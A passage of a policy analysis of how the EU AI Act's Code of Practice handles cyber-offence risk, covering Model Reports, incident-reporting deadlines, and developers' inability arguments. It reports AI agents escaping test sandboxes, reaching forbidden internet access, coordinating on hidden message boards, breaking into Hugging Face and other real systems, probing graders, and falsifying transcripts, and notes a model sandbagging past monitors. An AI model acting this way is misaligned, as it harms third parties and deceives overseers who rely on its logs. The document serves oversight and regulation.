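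The AI Office gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five are enough to show what a typical run looks like, but they will probably miss rare behaviour. If the model cheats in one run out of 20, five random samples have only a 23% chance of including a case. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, and the provider must also hand over particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, even if the AI Office doesn't ask. This duty to hand over particular transcripts matters more for rare events, but the provider has to have found them first.

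Other parts of the report give the AI Office context:

- The provider describes the model, its versions, how people use it and how it should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions (Measure 7.1). For cyber offence, this should show where the provider draws the line between helping defenders and helping attackers.
- It describes its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months (Measure 7.3).
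- It supplies any available reports from external evaluators and explains why it chose them, or why it had none (Measure 7.4).
- It reports developments that change the wider risk, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow (Measure 7.5). Monitors that look for attacks often rely on that reasoning.

### Deadlines and the public version

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact the report only where national security law requires this. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay.

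The interim Model Report has to include only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the wider risk. It can leave out the test results, so the AI Office may have the provider's conclusion without most of the evidence for about three weeks after release, which is a long time for a model that is strong at hacking.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because under Measure 10.2 the provider publishes a summary only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the provider may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its protections. A "similarly safe or safer" model needs no public summary. Few people outside the AI Office can therefore check the provider's reasoning, though there are good reasons not to publish transcripts of working attacks.

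### When a released model gets better at hacking

A provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Measure 7.6 gives examples: one of the listed conditions has been met, the model's capabilities or uses have changed, a serious incident or near miss has occurred, or new evidence suggests that the assessment was wrong.

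Suppose a provider releases a model on 1 March. In testing, it took control of simulated company networks in 15 of 300 runs, or 5%, well below a tier that begins at 20%. In June, an independent developer publishes a free harness that helps the model keep notes and recover from mistakes. With the harness, the model succeeds in 75 of 300 runs, or 25%. The original justification no longer holds, because the model now exceeds the 20% threshold even though nobody has changed the model itself.

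The provider must repeat the assessment and update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". Once it has confirmed the update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. The Code doesn't define a reasonable time, and criminals could download the harness the day it appears, so the provider should tighten access to the model before finishing the paperwork.

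The rule is stricter if the provider builds the harness itself and offers it to customers. The provider must then complete the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the harness. This seems fair, since the provider controls the release date only when the harness is its own.

If the model is among the most capable that the provider has on the market, an updated report is also due at least every six months, so by 1 September in this example. The provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies, and available tools and access have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. To rely on the first exception, a provider would need to have tried the tools that have appeared since March, because otherwise it could not know that nothing had changed.

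### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring from the model's release until its retirement. The provider uses it to find out whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. If the provider builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

Of the 11 example methods the Code lists, the most useful for cyber offence are probably searching known malware, software repositories and public forums for signs of the model's use, analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy, and collecting information about customers who break the rules. Ten accounts that scan the same kind of remote-access software across hundreds of manufacturers would be a strong warning sign. For a downloadable model, the provider has to rely mostly on malware, forums and reports from victims.

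The provider must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable released version, that version's written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt. External access is valuable because a provider that examines only its own logs may miss problems it didn't think to look for.

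The AI Office discussed real-world use at a Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Two days later, OpenAI began investigating an alert that led it to the year's most serious known incident. Monitoring customers would not have caught the incident, because the models involved were running in OpenAI's internal tests.

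### How quickly a provider must report an incident

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
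| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident even if its model was only indirectly involved, or if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model was involved. If criminals use a model to black out a city for an afternoon, the provider might argue that the two-day limit doesn't apply because the disruption was reversible. It would still have to report within five days, which is the deadline for a serious cyber-attack.

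The first report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the provider's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider must file an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report, which must include a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to deal with the related risks. The provider keeps its records for at least five years. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

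Each deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider with poor monitoring has more time to report. To prevent this, the Code requires providers to look for incidents, for instance in police and media reports, and to make it easier for users and others to report them. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The Hugging Face incident

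In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment during an internal cyber evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the models' involvement on 21 July and gave a fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August.

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI ran many agents (copies of a model working on tasks with tools) and intended them to work in isolation without internet access. It had reduced their safeguards for the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

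The trouble began during training, two months before the attack:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared service for installing software |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the shared service. OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the service |
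| 8 July | With the evaluations running again, agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login details and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. Agents have also gained control of one of its research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models with the intrusion |

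The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Before OpenAI contacted it, the company had begun to reconstruct what happened.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Agents had earned high scores by cheating, which reinforced the habit, and they rarely gave up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

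Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted an outside investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden texts, but their reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

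The investigation has clear limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. They took no payment but used about USD 400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. They did not cover the early incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster, so the public account of both comes largely from OpenAI, although the company worked with outside advisers.

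Two of the findings affect how far the AI Office can trust a Model Report on cyber offence. The agents pooled their work and achieved things that none could have managed alone, so a provider that tests each agent in isolation may report too low a capability, especially if an attacker could run hundreds of them together. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. The falsified parts showed a different command from the one the agent had run. Random samples are weaker evidence if the model can edit them, so a provider needs records that the model cannot edit.

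OpenAI connected the breach to its models on 20 July. If it counts as a serious breach, the Code would require a first report within five days, by 25 July. If the five days had run from the break-in on 11 July, they would have ended before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Herbosch and co-author Hannes Bastians confirm that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

The signs in May are harder to classify, but they look like a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting a near miss, though a near miss can be a reason to update a Model Report. The lack of a deadline is a weakness, because a warning in May would have been far more useful than a thorough report in August.

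### Anthropic's incidents and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so five random samples would almost certainly include none of them.

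All three happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, the security company that later evaluated GPT-6 Astra. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. It then used stolen login details to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

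Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for the faulty set-up but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, yet this did not lead it to stop the attack. The incidents are also weaker evidence of hacking ability than OpenAI's, because the Claude models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown flaws.

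The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. So for about three months nobody could report the first of them, and identifying them might have taken longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that such reports "are not just a tick-box".

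In another case, OpenAI filed no formal report after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed one. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv) adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

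The Commission is examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission has asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how each company has changed its risk assessments and security since.

### Do the duties cover a model still in testing?

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties applied to it.

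The narrow reading starts from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), points out that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), reaches much the same result from the Act's definitions. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from its definition of a general-purpose AI model, and defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If this reading is right, the duty to report incidents begins only at release.

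The Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. The wording of Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that this covers only the development of models that later reach the market.

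The exemption also doesn't cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The effects are real, but "real-world testing" most naturally describes something the tester planned.

On the text alone, the narrow reading seems slightly stronger, at least for a prototype that the company never meant to release. It has the odd result, though, that a company would have to report an attack by a model with customers but not the same attack by a more capable model with no customers.

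This is why Herbosch and Bastians' warning that later incidents may not be reportable is worrying. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with the "pre-release" research model also involved in the attack, which implies that Sol was already available. Even on the narrow reading, then, the reporting duty could attach to a model on the market. If the research model had acted alone, there would have been no such model, and the incident might not have been reportable. Anthropic's third incident, which involved only an internal research model, comes close to this case.

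A signatory can argue that the Code doesn't cover a prototype that is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. The Code also supports the opposite reading, since Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle" and a recital includes development before release.

The Code offers a partial workaround, because an incident involving a *similar* model is also a possible reason to update a Model Report. "Similar" means having materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparable scale alone doesn't make the two similar in the Code's sense, but OpenAI would need a good argument for leaving Sol's report unchanged, especially as Sol was also involved in the incident. Any other signatory with a comparable model on the market would need one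 too. Anthropic's search of its own records shows that treating a competitor's incident as a warning can be useful.

An updated Model Report is still a poor substitute for an incident report. It has no five-day deadline, and a company with nothing similar on the market would not have to write one.

In the US, California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories apply only when there is actual harm, such as bodily injury. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" that existing reporting laws covered the Hugging Face breach.

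The clearest solution would be for EU legislators to tie the reporting duty to harm outside the company, whether or not the model is on the market. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are already asking whether the Act needs an update for models in testing. Until the Act changes, a signatory whose prototype breaks into somebody else's systems should report it within five days anyway. It loses little by reporting, and a company that relies on the exemption would be taking a position the Commission has publicly rejected.

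## How developers' own inability reasoning compares with the Code

Before the Code existed, AI companies often justified releasing a model with an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rulebook for severe risks, explains that until April 2025 "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold, so it could no longer make that argument for its best model.

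The Code accepts evidence of inability, but a signatory has to do more with that evidence than companies used to.

### The argument in five steps

For the invented attacks on European manufacturers, an inability argument would run like this:

1. These scenarios cover the ways in which the model could contribute to large-scale cyber harm.
2. In each scenario, the attackers need a capability they lack, such as writing exploits for remote-access software.
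3. A set of tests stands in for that capability. Any model that had it would pass at least some of them.
4. The model fails the tests, even with its safeguards off and with good tools.
5. The model therefore can't give the attackers what they lack, so it doesn't materially raise the risk.

The UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, and GovAI published an early version of this structure as a proof of concept in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a similar sketch but warns that such an argument might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Both borrow the idea of a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

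Step 3 works only if the tests are easier than the real attack, because a model that fails a harder test might still be able to carry out the attack. Passing an easier test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since the real attack is more difficult. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework, the public document it wrote for the Code and for California's AI law, that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

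### Where each step can break

OpenAI's list of catastrophic cyber scenarios may be too short. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's abilities and safeguards, names three: an exploit that could spread as a worm, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A model could be useless for all three and still help criminals carry out hundreds of ransomware attacks. OpenAI also assesses attacks that Astra might start without an authorised request. The breach of Hugging Face showed why a list covering only human attackers would be incomplete.

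Step 2 can fail when a person supplies a capability the model lacks. When OpenAI's security experts tested whether Astra could break into hardened software (software with strong built-in defences), they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. That suited a threshold about attacks without human help. But as the system card acknowledges, a human researcher normally directs this kind of work and keeps the model away from dead ends. A model that failed OpenAI's test might still have succeeded with an expert's help, and ten professional criminals would include such experts.

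The tests go out of date quickly. On one capture-the-flag exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because scores were too close to the maximum.

Test errors that lower scores are a more serious problem for an inability argument than errors that raise them. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was partly due to its memory of old vulnerabilities. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. This kind of error makes a model look more capable than it is, so an inability argument can still hold. By contrast, OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark,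 SEC-bench Pro, could not accurately trace the cause of some flaws, which put a ceiling on scores. If a developer's threshold lay above that ceiling, no model could have reached it.

The results on hardened targets show how much step 4 depends on elicitation. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence, since by the formula given earlier a model that solves about 35% of such challenges could also fail all seven. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 helper agents and many hours, and it broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took over a hardened operating-system kernel from an ordinary user's account within 12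 hours. Someone who saw only Irregular's results might have argued that Astra was below OpenAI's top threshold.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is also becoming harder to rule out. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model was able to underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. Astra did extremely well in its cyber tests, so this doesn't suggest that it held back there. But if the next model scores low, finding no sandbagging in its reasoning will be weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. The Preparedness Framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

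Even if the first four steps hold, the last one may not follow. Suppose the model can't write exploits and fails every exploit test, so the criminal groups still succeed in 8% of their attempts and each success still costs EUR 2 million. But the model helps them research victims and write messages, so they make 1,500 attempts a year instead of 1,000. Successful attacks rise from 80 to 120, which adds EUR 80 million of harm a year.

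The argument holds only if all five steps do, so a developer that is 90% confident in each step, given the earlier ones, should be only 59% confident in the whole argument. A model can be harmless even if the argument fails, so the remaining 41% is not the probability that the model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two sets of cyber levels, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the first its foundation and says the second applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The top two levels match closely.

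| Preparedness Framework | Governance Framework | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | Tier 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| High | Tier 2 | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical | Tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

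The tiers clearly meet the first of the Code's three conditions, because they describe capabilities. OpenAI also calls them measurable, but this is less clear, because engineers could disagree about what "reasonably hardened", "many" and "novel" mean. OpenAI does set scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but its final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also considers other evidence. The Governance Framework is a public summary, so the fuller version the AI Office receives may be more precise.

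OpenAI has published numbers of this kind for biology. In one test related to its Critical biology threshold, a model predicts which variants of a virus's shell will work. Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. This inability argument is in current use, and it shows how close the model came. For cyber, OpenAI judged Astra against the two conditions for Critical, which are stated in words rather than numbers.

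The published tiers do not meet the third condition, which requires a tier that the model has not reached. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and Astra meets that threshold. Astra had therefore reached every cyber tier in the May 2026 text, and OpenAI needed a fourth. That tier could reasonably be based on the fully hardened targets that Astra failed against in Irregular's tests.

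The two frameworks also differ on how much harm counts. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or USD 1 billion in damage from a single incident, which may be based more on California's law than on the Code. A worm that caused USD 10 billion in damage would count under the Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. An argument that a model can't cause severe harm as the Preparedness Framework defines it therefore doesn't show that the model's risk is acceptable under the Code, even if every test result is correct.

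### How Anthropic's policy has changed

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next capability threshold. This resembles the Code's safety margin, but outsiders can't check what counts as far enough unless the company gives a number. The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

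Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The policy, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, is organised largely around risk reports and includes rules for outside review of them. That structure appears closer to the Code's Model Report than a set of thresholds.

The five versions between February and July also show how quickly these policies change. A company can revise a voluntary policy whenever it likes, while the Code requires signatories to explain each change to the AI Office.

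### How OpenAI's conclusions changed

OpenAI's published decisions show an inability argument weakening and then failing over about 17 months.

| Date | OpenAI's conclusion about cyber capability |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Its most advanced models aren't capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards |
| December 2025 | It should plan as though each new model could reach High |
| February 2026 | It releases the first model that it treats as High |
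| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol is High but not Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | It can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra meets the Critical threshold |

The December entry comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. At that point, OpenAI did not yet have a model for which its inability argument failed, but it was already preparing for one.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra could do everything in the Critical definition. An inability argument fails at that point, because the developer has to show that the capability is absent. Without waiting for proof that the model was Critical, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It took another 25 days to conclude that the model was Critical.

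The final decision drew on much more evidence than the saturated benchmark. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra exploited them at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra also succeeded against ten of 22 targets modelled partly on OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol succeeded against one. Together with the expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system, these results are strong evidence of capability.

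OpenAI released Astra two days after that decision, arguing that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Its safety argument now rested on what users could get the model to do, rather than on what the model could do. OpenAI's automated search found jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Four outside companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. An inability argument would have needed none of this testing, which is why developers prefer to use one for as long as they can.

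### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI published it in April 2025, with the safety and security chapter of the Code.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | That the model is below a capability threshold or, if not, that safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | Why each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, whichever tier the model is in |
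| Severity and probability | Severity shapes the choice of thresholds; OpenAI assesses the remaining risk once a model needs safeguards | An estimate of both for every identified risk |
| Elicitation | Best available tools and almost no refusals; the result is a lower bound | State of the art, and at least a match for the attackers in the scenarios and for expected use |
| Outside testing | When OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and it is feasible | Compulsory for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
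| Margin | OpenAI includes uncertainty in its assessment | A margin for changes in the risk, errors in testing and failing safeguards |
| Updating | When a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | When the justification is materially undermined, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Disclosure | Public results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions | A full report to the AI Office, and a public summary only where necessary |
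| If the model is too capable | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | No development, release or use until the provider has made the risk acceptable |

Developers' own reasoning and the Code are very close on elicitation. OpenAI's rule that a test result is a lower bound is arguably clearer than the Code, because it applies even when a team has done everything right.

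The public gets more information under OpenAI's own policy than under the Code. The company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, and the Astra system card is far more detailed than the high-level summary the Code requires. CSET criticises the Code for requiring only a summary, and a provider that cut its system cards to the legal minimum would leave outside researchers worse off.

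Outside testing is where the Code is most clearly stricter than OpenAI's own policy. A signatory must have outside testing done unless one of the two exceptions in Appendix 3.5 applies. OpenAI did have Irregular test Astra, but under its own policy it could have decided that the release didn't warrant outside tests. The Governance Framework is scarcely firmer, since it provides that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

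A smaller difference that could matter for cyber offence is in the exception to the six-monthly report for unchanged models. The Code's exception covers tendencies, tools and access as well as capabilities. The Governance Framework lets OpenAI skip the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and doesn't mention tendencies, tools or access. If OpenAI gave a model new network tools, an attacker could do much more with it, but OpenAI's engineers might see no change in its underlying capabilities. OpenAI does separately list changes in how it uses a model as a possible reason for an update, but only if they materially increase risk.

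The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. These conditions are better than none, but several companies could still weaken their safeguards in response to one another. The Code has no equivalent clause. A signatory that relaxed its safeguards would have to justify the risk again, and pointing to a competitor's release would not show that the risk was acceptable.

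### What inability still achieves under the Code

A good inability argument still helps a signatory. If a model is well below the lowest worrying tier, even with the safety margin included, the provider can usually accept the cyber risk without relying on refusals or monitoring, so it needs to test those safeguards only lightly. If the model fails even easy tasks, the provider may be able to use simpler methods throughout.

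Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers "similarly safe or safer" models, reduces the provider's work the most. The provider compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and shows that the new one adds no material risk, without having to show that it is incapable in absolute terms.

A model can qualify as a reference model for cyber offence in two ways. Either the provider has put it through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and filed its Model Report, or the model was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The second route is probably a practical concession, since no model had a Model Report in mid-2025. In both cases, the provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which normally rules out a competitor's closed model, and there must be no other reasonable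 grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model is not allowed to score materially higher than its reference, so the older references are of little use for today's leading models. They mainly help providers of small, cheap models that are no better at hacking than the best models of early 2025. Even GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, just too late to qualify automatically, scored 27% on the capture-the-flag exercise, far below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

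A recent model can be a reference even if it is very good at hacking, because "safe" in Appendix 2 means that the provider has accepted the risk. Once OpenAI had completed the full process for Astra and filed its report, Astra could in principle serve as the reference for a slightly weaker successor. The successor would still need comparable safeguards, because the provider has to compare those too, and a model with the same benchmark scores but weaker refusals would not be similarly safe.

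When a provider uses this route repeatedly, small increases in capability can add up. Suppose a model takes over simulated networks in 10% of 300 runs. Its successor succeeds in 11%, a difference too small to detect with that many runs, and becomes the reference for the next model. After ten such releases, the success rate is 20%, the level at which Tier 3 began in the earlier invented example. The tiers should catch this, because they still apply to similarly safe models. But the provider could have made most of those releases without any outside cyber evaluation. It should therefore compare each new model with the first reference in the chain as well as the latest one, and the AI Office should ask for both comparisons.

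References can also lose their status, for instance if a new harness shows that an old model is far better at hacking than anybody thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete all the work it had skipped. Six months is a long time in this field, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nearly tripled GPT-5's score in three.

### Where failing the tests is not enough

Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model's results on automated tests stay below the scores set in advance, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. A signatory to the Code with the same results still has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, explain why the risk is acceptable, and list the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

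For the manufacturers, the estimate might combine two earlier figures. Three hundred failed runs can't rule out a 1% chance of success per attempt, so attacks that the model runs itself could cause up to EUR 60 million of harm a year. Help with research and messages might add EUR 80 million by enabling human attackers to make more attempts. The total of EUR 140 million is well below the invented limit of EUR 500 million, so the provider can probably accept the risk from this scenario. But if the provider had used an inability argument, it would have recorded no material risk and could then have counted the scenario as zero when adding up the risk from all its scenarios.

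The provider must also state which findings would change its conclusion. Two obvious ones are a public harness that lets the model succeed in more than 1% of runs, and evidence that groups using the model make more than 1,500 attempts a year. Companies that rely on a pass-or-fail capability result have less reason to look for the second, because no capability test would show how many attempts groups make.

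For a very weak model, the principle of proportionality allows a short estimate with little supporting detail. A model just below a threshold needs more care, because a small error in testing could change the decision.

### Does the Code only write down existing practice?

OpenAI tends to describe the Code as an extension of its existing practice. OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* calls the Code "a workable Code of Practice based on industry best practices". *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, points out that the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023 and that the Governance Framework builds on it. The company lists its system cards, outside testers and work with government institutes as support for the Code's aims.

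Good evidence supports this reading. GovAI writes that developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including the AI Act. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the Code's third draft measure by measure and collects relevant passages from the documents of more than a dozen companies. Company policies included thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and safeguards that grow with capability before the Code did. The companies also borrowed from one another. OpenAI based its criteria for which risks to track partly on the framework of Meta, which later refused to sign the Code.

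But a similar passage in a company's policy doesn't show that the company or its competitors do what the Code requires. CSET, which takes the opposite view, cites assessments of company practice which found that almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk. It also cites a report that found fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. The leading companies have improved since those 2025 findings, as the Astra system card shows, but OpenAI's testing can't be taken as typical of the industry.

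OpenAI's July statement is rather weak evidence that its practice matches the Code on cyber risk. Its main example is cybersecurity, but it covers giving trusted defenders in Europe access to advanced models, which is a real safeguard and benefit. The statement contains no cyber threshold, test result or risk estimate, and doesn't mention the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had connected to its models 11 days earlier. A week after the statement, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

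The first reading is mostly right about testing, where the Code requires little that the most careful developers hadn't already promised. The second is right about what happens after the tests. Few company policies required a written estimate of harm from a model that had failed them, and a company could waive its own rule on outside evaluators without having to explain why to a regulator. A signatory that only relabels its old thresholds as "systemic risk tiers" will still have the harder part of the work to do.

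## How the AI Office can check a provider's claims

A Model Report is the provider's own account of a product it wants to sell. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to check these reports, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. It can ask questions, test the model, demand changes, have the model withdrawn and fine the company. The AI Office does most of this work, and by early December asking questions was the only one of these powers it was publicly known to have used.

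### Requests for information

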